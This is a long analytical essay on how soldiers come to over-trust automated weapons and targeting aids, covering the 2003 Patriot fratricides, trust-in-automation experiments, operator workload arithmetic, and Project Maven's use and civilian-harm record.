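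The crew had few good checks available. Electronic identification should have shown that the Tornado was friendly, but Patriot's equipment for this was unreliable. Operators can also query the system about a classification, though the Army didn't add this to their training until after the war. Above all, the crew needed to know that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Testers had already found this problem, but the Army had neither fixed it nor covered it in training. With a minute to decide, a crew that had never heard of this error was unlikely to suspect it.

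Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile that destroyed the battery, according to Ding, though nobody was hurt. Pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often, and they evidently trusted the system less than its own crews did.

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley explains how this precaution contributed to the next death, about a week after the F-16 incident:

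1. Radar interference produced a false track, and Patriot classified it as a ballistic missile. Ding says this could happen when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare for a possible shot.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either didn't know or had forgotten. The first available launcher fired.
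4. The missile turned on its own seeker near the place where the target should have been. There was no ballistic missile, but there was a US Navy F/A-18. The missile hit it and killed the pilot.

Nobody had chosen to shoot at the F/A-18, and Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew what they had hit. The crew that shot down the Tornado apparently acted on a wrong classification, which is a commission error, whereas the director in the F/A-18 case misunderstood what his own order would make the machine do. More scepticism about Patriot's labels might have prevented that order, but so might a display that reminded him of the mode.

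An operator could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board decided that there had been enough evidence to justify an abort and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley thought that the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board's reasoning showed hindsight bias, because the crews in both shootings had done what the Army had trained them to do.

Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. Ding counts three incidents in 12 by including the F-16, although Patriot did not fire at it. Both figures are alarming, but neither measures how often the software was wrong, because they leave out the aircraft that Patriot tracked and nobody shot at.

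### Trust, training, equipment or procurement

In early 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate the Patriot shootings. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that he worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". In an email that reached Hawley, he asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

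Hawley, who worked on the study, agreed that the Army had trusted Patriot naively. But he blamed the institution more than the soldiers at the consoles, because it had taught crews to rely on the system without question and drilled them in fixed procedures that were little use in unfamiliar situations. He concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Pentagon required "positive human control" over such systems, but in his experience officials considered a "warm body" at the controls enough to meet the requirement.

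The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, put more weight on equipment. According to Ding, a board task force found in 2005 that Patriot's system for telling friend from foe had performed poorly in Iraq. The same fault had appeared in training exercises, and the task force was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. It also recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which suggests that its members did not think better equipment would be enough.

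Ding thinks the usual explanations start too late in Patriot's development. In his view, the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, fixed the design early and put off most user testing until changes had become difficult and expensive. Engineers met their technical requirements, and soldiers had to cope with the remaining problems. He argues that even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because the identification faults left them too little time and information to overrule the machine.

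This objection affects what counts as over-reliance. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado really had no better information, they did not over-rely on the machine by following it, however much they trusted it. The Army did, because it had years to act on its own test results and still sent Patriot to Iraq with the fault uncorrected and crews who did not know about it.

But Ding may discount training too much. A minute is enough time to question a classification if a crew knows that this type of classification is often wrong. He also accepts that the crews were relatively inexperienced and depended too much on automated outputs. Much of his evidence about Patriot comes from Hawley, who makes the same complaint about procurement. Hawley's laboratory began by studying the crews' vigilance, then widened its study to 20 years of Patriot's history, and finally warned against blaming operators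 too much.

The explanations therefore conflict less than they seem to. A working identification system would probably have saved the Tornado even with a credulous Patriot crew. It might not have saved the F/A-18, because Patriot was reacting to a missile that did not exist. Better training could have helped in both cases, but nobody can say by how much, because there were only two fatal shootings and no comparable crews with different training faced the same situations. Hawley's claim that Patriot's reputation made crews complacent is also an experienced insider's judgment, supported by what the Army did to its training, rather than a measurement of how crews' checking changed.

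Kahn and colleagues write that the Army relied more on the machine with Patriot while the Navy relied more on people with Aegis, and they attribute the difference to training, doctrine and procedures. The comparison shows that over-reliance is partly an organisation's choice, but it doesn't show that relying on people is safe, since a Navy ship caused the worst of these disasters.

### What the Army changed

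The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, first responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by barring crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, according to Hawley, there were no more missiles to shoot down. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

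The Army also made lasting changes. Hawley thought the most important was accepting that Patriot could be wrong. The Army added oversight of decisions to fire, and trainees practised situations like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's classifications.

Hawley did not think the Army's changes to training were enough. Courses were not substantially longer, and most of the new material had been added to an old curriculum. The Army still moved soldiers out of hands-on jobs before they became proficient. Hawley did not want it to abandon automatic mode, because people cannot keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles and a crew that interferes too much can also get soldiers killed. He wanted crews with enough experience to know when to trust the system. In tests of Patriot's software upgrades, incidents like those of 2003 were still happening, particularly when a test departed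 from its script and operators met something they had not trained for.

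## 1992 to 2012: how a run of good results turns into deference

Hawley wanted Patriot crews with enough experience to know when to trust the system, but experience can also lead operators to trust it too much. They learn about a machine mostly from its results, and after enough good results they stop looking closely at the next one. Between 1992 and 2012, psychologists worked out much of how this happens, starting with a simulated pasteurisation plant.

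### How trust rises and falls

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray simulated a pasteurising plant, which had to heat a liquid enough to kill germs without spoiling it. Participants could run parts of the process by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. The plant developed faults, some brief and some lasting, and participants rated their trust in it throughout. Moray argued elsewhere that a missed failure does not prove complacency.

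Trust rose while the automation worked, fell after a fault and recovered slowly. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), shows that a fault went on affecting trust for several trials. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of the field, write that a first-order differential equation can describe the pattern. In its simplest form, the equation is the one for a hot drink cooling to room temperature:

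dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

Here T is the operator's present trust, T* is the level it would settle at if the machine kept performing as it does now, and the time constant τ measures how slowly trust approaches T*. After a time τ, about 37% of the original gap between T and T* remains. So if an operator's time constant is 20 cases and the machine suddenly gets worse, she still has more than a third of her misplaced trust 20 cases later.

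Participants' use of the automatic controllers depended on both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in doing the job themselves. They tended to choose manual control when that confidence was high and their trust was low. A model combining trust, self-confidence and each person's general leaning explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much participants used the three controllers.

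A machine's errors seem to reduce people's trust in it less when they have little confidence in themselves. Lee and See describe a study of a navigation aid for drivers, in which the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance less in an unfamiliar city than in a familiar one. Soldiers who have just arrived in a country are in a position much like that of drivers in an unfamiliar city.

Trust affected how often operators checked the automation as well as whether they used it. In the last of his four experiments, Lee found that operators looked more often at the automation they distrusted. Muir and Moray, who also used a simulated pasteuriser, reported in 1996 that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it.

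### What trust ought to match

Lee and See want trust to be calibrated, and also to have what they call resolution and specificity. Trust has poor resolution if large differences in a machine's ability produce only small differences in trust, as when an operator feels about equally comfortable whether software is right 99% of the time or 80% of the time. Trust is specific if it attaches to a particular function or mode of the machine and changes when conditions change.

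Patriot shows why trust in a machine should be specific to each function. Even if Patriot had performed as well against Scuds as the Army believed, that was little evidence that it could recognise a Tornado. People can make this kind of distinction. In the pasteurisation experiments, a fault in one controller did not lower participants' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. But participants could see which controller had failed, whereas a Patriot crew that had seen no failures had no way of knowing which function to doubt.

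Trust can also come from other people. Lee and See mention an experiment in which false alarms made participants slower to respond to warnings, until they heard gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were. Written descriptions can have a similar effect. Muir and Moray's participants, who had read what the automation was for, trusted it at first largely on faith, and only later on its dependability and predictability. When Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the experiment with undergraduates, the best predictor of trust was dependability rather than faith. It is therefore uncertain how much a machine's reputation matters once people have used it themselves, though air defence crews seldom use their weapon in combat.

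### Success reduces attention, and inattention hides errors

Trust and reliance reinforce each other. Operators who use a machine see it work, so they trust it more and watch it less, while those who don't use it seldom see it succeed and have little reason to trust it more. Lee and See point out that once operators rely on a machine, this trust may keep growing even if the machine occasionally goes wrong. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one person to automate everything and another to do everything by hand.

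Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey put attention at the centre of this loop in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same process. In their account, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The machine performs well, and the operator comes to expect that it will go on doing so.
2. She gives more of her attention to other work and less to the raw data.
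3. The machine makes an error. She misses it, or sees the contradictory data without taking it in.
4. Usually nothing bad follows, or nothing she hears about, so the error looks to her like another success.
5. Her expectation grows stronger, and she checks even less.

If she notices a failure, the loop reverses, because she then expects less of the machine and checks it more closely. But the less she checks, the fewer failures she notices, apart from those with consequences nobody could miss.

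Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. The loop would explain this, because practising with a machine that nearly always works gives people more of the experience that causes complacency. Lee and See report that researchers repeated the 1993 monitoring experiment with highly experienced pilots and with rarer faults, and got the same results.

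The evidence that a trusting personality causes this deference is poor. In one experiment with automation of constant reliability, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4% of the failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine.

An operator might stop checking a machine simply because she has learned through repetition that she does not need to act, so complacency may not require much of an attitude. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, Farrell and Lewandowsky built a computer simulation of an operator from a network of simple connected units. It reproduced both the drop in monitoring and the finding that people monitor better when a machine's reliability varies.

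Some missed errors may have causes other than this loop. Alberdi and colleagues point out that an operator's use of a computer also depends on the particular case, her skills and the machine's design. A case that is hard for the software may also be hard for her, so some operators who appear to have stopped checking may have checked and reached the wrong answer.

### How long a careful operator keeps checking

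In a simple model with numbers invented for illustration, even an operator who reasons carefully can end up checking too little. She uses a decision aid that labels contacts, and she knows nothing about it beforehand. Checking a label takes her 1 unit of effort and catches 90% of errors. An error that gets through counts as a loss of 200 on the same scale.

If the aid's error rate is p, a check saves 0.9 × 200 × p = 180p units on average. The check itself takes 1 unit, so it is worthwhile only if p is greater than 1/180, or about 0.56%.

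She doesn't know p, so she estimates it from the cases she has seen. If she first treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then by the rule of succession her best estimate after n cases without an error is 1/(n+2). After ten such cases the estimate is 1/12, or about 8%, and checking is clearly worthwhile. After 178 it is 1/180, and she stops checking because it is no longer worthwhile on her figures.

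Whether she is right to stop checking depends on the true error rate. The table assumes that while she is still checking, she eventually learns of every error, including those her checks miss.

| True error rate | Operators who see no error in 178 cases | Average cost per case without checking | Average cost per case with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 70% | 0.4 | 1.04 |
| 1% | 17% | 2 | 1.2 |
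| 10% | Almost none | 20 | 3 |

If the machine's error rate is 0.2%, the operator is right to stop checking. If it is 1%, checking is still worthwhile, but about 17% of operators (0.99 to the power 178) will have seen no error after 178 checks and will stop anyway. They have become complacent, although each drew a reasonable conclusion from what she saw.

Some of the others stop later. An operator who has seen one error needs 358 cases before her estimate falls to 1/180. If the work goes on indefinitely, about 27% of operators eventually stop checking.

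Changing the assumption about hidden errors makes little difference. If the errors a careful operator misses in her checks never come to light, she should allow for them, and she then stops checking after 198 faultless cases instead of 178. About 17% still reach that point.

Once she stops checking, she no longer collects the evidence that could correct her. Suppose the enemy changes tactics, or her unit moves from open sea to a busy coast, and the aid's error rate rises from 1% to 10%. Her average loss per case is now 20, when it would be only 3 if she were checking. If the aid had been this bad from the start, she would almost certainly have noticed within the first few dozen cases. A 10% error rate is plausible, since Israeli intelligence staff reportedly found roughly that rate when they checked a sample from Lavender, a program that marked people as suspected militants.

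Her rule is flawed because it counts only the error that a check might catch today, not what she would learn about the machine. A cleverer operator who cared about the next thousand cases would keep checking some of them even when the chance of catching an error in any one case no longer justified the effort. This is hard to keep doing alongside other work, because the checks usually show only that the machine is still working well.

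She stops sooner if strangers suffer most of the harm. If she feels only a quarter of it, she gives an error a weight of 50 and stops after 43 faultless cases. At a true error rate of 1%, about 65% of operators would see that many cases without an error. The machine's reputation also makes her stop sooner. If the stories she heard beforehand persuade her as much as 100 faultless cases would, she needs to see only 78 more, and about 46% of operators would get that far.

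Real people do not count cases like this and probably stop earlier. Participants in the 1993 experiment were monitoring badly by about 20 minutes, even though their program failed far more often than this aid does.

### Tests with military tasks

Experiments with simulated military tasks tested parts of this account. In 2007 Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people do a "sensor-to-shooter" task, choosing which enemy target to attack and which friendly unit should attack it. A decision aid sometimes only organised the relevant information and sometimes recommended what to do, in three versions that narrowed the options to different degrees. The aid was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

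Participants made decisions faster with correct automated help than by hand. When the more reliable aid was wrong, all three versions that made recommendations reduced accuracy more than the version that only organised information. At the lower reliability, wrong output reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid. A participant given organised information must still compare the options, so she may notice an error, while a recommendation lets her skip that step. This advantage seems to disappear if the information is wrong often enough.

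The 1993 experiment left open whether people defer more to a machine because it is more accurate. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) provides better evidence from a simulated air traffic control task in which participants had to detect aircraft on course to conflict. They were more accurate with an aid than without one when the aid was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. An aid that was right 95% of the time affected their choices more than one that was right 75% of the time. A computational model of their choices and response times suggested that they mostly weighed the poorer aid's answer against their own view, whereas the better aid's answer influenced their decisions more directly, as it would if they were deferring to it in judgments that lasted a few seconds.

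In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied a decision aid that might be mounted on a soldier's rifle. The device sends a signal to the person in the rifle's sights, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the device reports "unknown". That person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier with a broken transponder, so the right response depends on how often people reported as "unknown" are hostile. A soldier should hesitate more if 60% of them are hostile than if 90% are.

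Twenty-four participants did a simulated identification task with and without the aid, whose reliability varied. The researchers told half of them how reliable it was. They measured reliance by how far the aid shifted a participant's general readiness to label someone hostile, a subtler measure than how often participants agreed with the aid. Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience.

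They also found that participants' trust in the aid correlated with both their beliefs about its reliability and how much they relied on it, but those beliefs did not correlate directly with reliance. A soldier can apparently hold a fair opinion of a machine's accuracy and still rely on it more or less than that opinion warrants. The students in Skitka's flight experiment showed a similar mismatch.

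These small experiments had the same limits as the earlier simulations, and there is still little direct evidence from armed forces. Samotin (2026), who tested West Point cadets, describes the existing evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited.

### When people see the machine fail

The opposite reaction appeared in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), in which Dzindolet and colleagues reported three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and used a decision aid to help them decide whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier.

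The students began by assuming that the aid was trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes led students to trust it and rely on it more, even when it did not deserve that trust.

Lee and See describe a related study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people who expected a machine to be perfect stopped using it when they found it was not. People were also more willing to reject help from a machine than the same help from a person, although they said they preferred the machine. High initial trust may therefore be fragile when errors are easy to see. One mistake disproves a person's belief that the machine will always be right, and she may then forget to ask whether it is still better than she is.

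In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a single failure by a machine changed people's trust more than a single success did. The 75 participants each did 40 trials of a memory task, making their own choice, seeing the machine's recommendation and then making a final decision. A run of good results can still build trust, because a machine that is right 99% of the time provides 99 successes for every failure. But because each failure has a larger effect, trust can take a long time to recover from one.

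Trust also depends on whether the good or bad results come first. According to Lee and See, people who first encounter a machine while it is unreliable continue to trust and use it less after it improves. Trust holds up better when a machine starts out reliable and gets worse than when it starts out unreliable and gets better. Early experience can therefore lead a unit to ignore a machine that now works well or to rely on one that has deteriorated.

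Distrust, like deference, can hide evidence about how well a machine performs. Operators who switch to manual control no longer see what the automatic controller would have done, and Lee and See think this may be partly why trust never fully recovered in the pasteurisation experiments. A decision aid can keep showing its labels to a crew that ignores them, so the crew may notice if they start to be right. But once a crew takes a supervised weapon out of automatic mode, it gets less evidence of how well the weapon would have chosen targets.

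How much a failure damages trust depends on its predictability as well as its size. A small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large constant one, and people will use a faulty machine if they know about the fault in advance and can work around it. The level of reliability at which trust collapses also varies, and Lee and See cite estimates of 90%, 70% and 60% from different experiments.

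People also differ in which machine errors harm their performance most. *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance of Gunner's and Robotics Operator's Tasks* (Chen and Terrence, 2008), a US Army Research Laboratory study, simulated the job of a vehicle crew member who had to find targets for a gun while running a robot, with help from imperfect alerts. False alarms did more harm to people who reported good control over their attention, and missed targets did more harm to people who reported poor control. A plausible explanation is that the first group felt able to manage without the alerts and stopped heeding them after too many false ones, while the second group depended on them and missed whatever the machine missed. If so, the same unreliable machine can lead one soldier to distrust it and another to rely on it too much.

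The camouflage studies and the monitoring experiments may therefore have produced different results largely because of what participants could see. Dzindolet's students found out about the aid's errors and lost trust in it, whereas people monitoring a reliable program were often looking elsewhere when it failed. Something similar may explain the contrast between Patriot crews and the pilots who flew near them. A radar lock on a friendly aircraft frightened the pilot, who knew at once that the system had picked the wrong target, but it could pass without consequence for the crew on the ground.

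## 2000 to 2025: fewer people in the decision, and less independent ones

An operator who stops checking does less damage if someone else checks after her, so armed forces often have several people review a proposed target before anyone attacks it. How well this works depends on how many people review the target and whether each judges it independently. A machine that performs well can reduce both the number of reviewers and their independence, because commanders need fewer people to run it and those who remain rely on the same output.

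### How many machines one person can run

In the early 2000s, most unmanned aircraft needed several people each, and engineers wanted one person to control several machines. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one user can operate effectively at once. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to put it right:

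fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for five minutes by itself and then needs one minute of attention. During those five minutes the operator can attend to five other drones, so she can run six in all. If she cuts each interaction to ten seconds, she has time for 30 others and can run 31.

Trust can shorten an interaction, just as a clearer display can. If the operator spent most of the minute checking a target that the drone had proposed, she can save 50 seconds by approving it without a proper look. The formula gives 31 in either case because it measures time, not the quality of decisions. Trust can also lengthen the neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich noted that users who distrust a robot intervene much sooner.

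Staffing can then make the shorter check permanent. An operator who checks six drones for ten seconds each is idle about 80% of the time, so her commander may reasonably give her more drones and move her colleagues elsewhere. Once she has 31, she can't go back to one-minute checks even if she becomes suspicious, because a full round would take 31 minutes and each drone needs her attention again after five. If the commander adds ten more, she has to cut each check to seven and a half seconds, this time because she is short of time rather than because she trusts the machine.

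The formula also flatters the operator, since it assumes she notices at once when a machine needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting for a person:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the operator who spends ten seconds on each check takes an average of 50 seconds to notice that a drone needs attention, the number of drones she can manage at once falls from 31 back to six.

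Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. In the most automated of four software versions, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, which made each drone a supervised weapon. Accounting for the measured delays reduced the predicted fan-out (the number of drones one operator can control) by 36% for this version and by as much as 67% for the others. Problems the operator had not noticed caused 63% of the delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

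Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. In one version, the computer recommended schedule changes to lighten the operators' workload, but the operators became fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones.

The same arithmetic applies to people who review targets from a decision aid. If software proposes 600 targets an hour and each review takes a minute, a unit needs ten reviewers working without a break, but it needs only two if each review takes ten seconds.

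### From 2,000 people to 20

The Pentagon's best-known attempt to save analysts' time is Project Maven. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. In 2017 the deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, set up the Maven team under a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, to bring AI into military operations. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over as the main industry partner.

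The project's main product for targeting, the Maven Smart System, is a decision aid. It combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors on one map, marks possible targets, suggests which unit could strike them and passes requests up the chain of command. US forces have used it in the 2026 war with Iran.

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, developed its version through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people consider the most efficient such cell in US military history. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

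The comparison shows that 20 people with Maven could process targets about as well as the earlier organisation, at least in an exercise, but not that they were as good at noticing a target that nobody should attack. The corps was firing at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell was fighting a war. Probasco does not publish the measure of performance, but she writes that the corps's commander assessed progress by the efficiency of targeting, and a unit can process targets efficiently even if many of them are wrong.

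The headcounts may not be comparable either. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the 2,000 as support staff, so many of them may never have judged a target. The figure of 20 may also leave out the contractors' engineers who worked alongside the soldiers. At least 21 companies helped build the system.

So these figures don't show how many human judgments disappeared. If most of the 2,000 people were fetching and copying data, the corps lost little judgment by doing without them. But people who handle data sometimes notice things outside their job, as when a clerk plotting coordinates by hand sees that they fall on a hospital.

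Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people did this, and all of them did nothing but review targets, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or 24 seconds from each of three people. With 2,000 reviewers, each decision would get two hours of one person's time.

### Whether a second person catches the machine's errors

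Keeping more people in the decision helps only if they catch errors that the others miss. Skitka and two colleagues tested this in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), using the flight simulation from the 1999 experiment. According to her report to NASA, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring.

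As before, the decision aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure.

If two observers work independently and each misses 31% of events, both will miss the same event about 10% of the time, so the pairs should have missed about 0.6 of the six events on average. A drop from 31% to 10% would probably have shown up with 48 pairs.

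Skitka had thought a second person might not help, because people often make less effort in a group. In an earlier experiment that she cites, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. But Skitka's own experiment doesn't establish that reduced effort was the reason. The co-pilots had sums to do, and some may have noticed an event without telling the pilot in time. Some events may also have been hard for anyone to spot, in which case two people would tend to miss the same ones even if both were trying.

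Telling participants they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Participants who learned about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

The participants were students using a simple decision aid, whereas a targeting cell has ranks, lawyers and formal approvals. In a simulation with professional pilots, NASA also found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews. No pilots flew alone in that study, so it could not show whether the second pilot had prevented any errors.

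### Three reviewers and one recommendation

A worked example shows how much harm deference can do. Suppose a machine proposes a bad target, such as a family's car that it has labelled as a militant's, and three people must approve the attack. Each misses 20% of bad targets when they look properly. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of bad targets.

Now suppose that each of them approves 70% of cases without looking. Each then misses that 70% of bad targets, plus 20% of the remaining 30%, for a total of 76%. If each skips cases at random, independently of the others, all three miss the same bad target about 44% of the time (0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76). If they all skip the same cases, they miss the 70% that nobody looks at and 0.8% of the rest, or just over 70%.

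| Reviewers | Bad targets approved, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three who always look | 8 |
| One who always looks | 200 |
| Three who each defer 70% of the time, in different cases | 439 |
| Three who defer 70% of the time, in the same cases | 702 |
| One who defers 70% of the time | 760 |

One person who always looks stops far more bad targets than three who usually don't.

Real reviewers would probably fall somewhere between the third and fourth rows. They see the same recommendation, perhaps with the same high confidence score, and are rushed at the same times. Later reviewers can also see that earlier ones approved the target, and may take the approval as evidence that somebody checked it. The first reviewer may be less careful because two more people will look. Even the figure of eight is optimistic, since three attentive people studying the same blurred image are likely to make some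 of the same mistakes.

The table also suggests why deference may lead to cuts. A commander who removes two of the three reviewers in the fourth row lets through 58 more bad targets in every 1,000. That is an increase of 8%, and it may look like a fair price for two people's time. The same cut in a unit whose reviewers always look would raise the number from eight to 200. Once people have stopped judging separately, most of their posts really are nearly useless, and the unit's record gives the commander little reason to keep them. (The 70% is invented. No army has published how often its reviewers approve a target without looking.)

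### The case for a smaller cell

Armies have good reasons to want fewer people in the process, most obviously speed. In the first Scarlet Dragon experiment, in 2020, soldiers used satellite images and algorithms to find an inflatable tank and pass its location to a Marine missile system. According to Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System*, passing the target took more than 12 hours, and the corps later reduced this to under a minute. A mobile missile launcher may move within 12 hours, and a commander who strikes its last known position may hit other people instead.

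Manual work also creates errors. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. If they copied a location eight times and made a mistake in 0.5% of copies, about 4% of the locations would end up wrong. Cukor said analysts had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In principle, a smaller cell could spend more time on judgment than a large one did.

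Extra reviewers can also block valid attacks. If three people each wrongly reject 10% of valid targets, independently of one another, and any of them can block a strike, together they reject about 27%. That may be acceptable in a planned strike on a building, but an air defence crew would be letting missiles through. Software can also keep monitoring through long quiet periods, when people tire.

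Without machines, much of the data would go unseen. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

The strength of these arguments for a smaller cell depends partly on how well the machine recognises things. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's figure could fall below 30% in snow. Analysts who deferred to software so much less accurate than they are would be over-relying on it, but the software could still be very useful. If analysts had time to watch only a tenth of the footage, they would find 84% of the tanks in that tenth, or about 8% of the total, while Maven could search all the footage and find 60%.

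Those rates cover only tanks that are really there. The risk to civilians depends more on how often the software labels a farm truck as a military vehicle and how often a person then corrects the mistake, and the rates don't measure either.

Software with a 60% success rate makes many visible errors, so its users have reason to keep checking it. Probasco reports that soldiers switched algorithms off when they noticed a drop in accuracy. On another occasion they saw performance worsen as the weather changed, and asked the developers to improve it. This is some evidence against the idea that small cells accept whatever Maven gives them, although it covers only the failures that soldiers noticed. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since these exercises. If so, its users now see fewer mistakes and have less reason to look for them.

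### Early strikes in Somalia

Exercises cannot show what happened to civilians when soldiers began using Maven in war. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for evidence in Somalia, in an analysis that the Intercept published jointly with Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. Maven reached an airbase there in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before that date and the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

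| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So the extra strikes account for around 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for around 19. Maven may still have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets and attack them sooner. The rates in the last row of the table are based on about nine strikes that harmed civilians in the first period and a little over 30 in the second. With numbers this small, the difference in rates could be due to chance.

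Other changes could explain much of the rise. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. Strikes surged in the following months, before Maven arrived. The "before" period therefore includes part of the surge, and nobody can separate the effect of the software from that of the rules.

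The early software was poor. According to Manson's book, the detection accuracy of the first Maven models was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. These figures are not for Somalia, where the models may have done better because the developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage.

Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That fairly answers people who say it did, but the analysis can't establish that AI increased harm or made targeting less accurate. It also contains nothing about over-reliance, because the records do not show what analysts saw or whether they checked it.

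He also describes a case from Syria that shows how hard it is to assign blame. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack on it. A man named Barakat later said he had been on his way home from work with two friends, both of whom died, and that he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is correct, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was treating it as hostile. It is not publicly known what else the commander looked at before deciding, or whether anyone advised against the attack.

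A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not. The US military keeps the number of Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria classified, and its records may not be good enough for such a study. Airwars (2026) investigated a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a 20-year-old student, apparently the first civilian death in an AI-assisted strike that the US military has officially accepted. A spokesperson responded that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes.

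## 2004 to 2026: what deference does to soldiers' moral agency

Since 2004, philosophers, engineers and lawyers have argued that reliance on machines can weaken all three parts of soldiers' moral agency: judging whether an act is right, acting on that judgment, and answering for the act. For example, an army that can't tell whether software helped choose a target will struggle to say who should answer for a bystander's death. These writers have mostly not tested the idea on soldiers.

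### The responsibility gap

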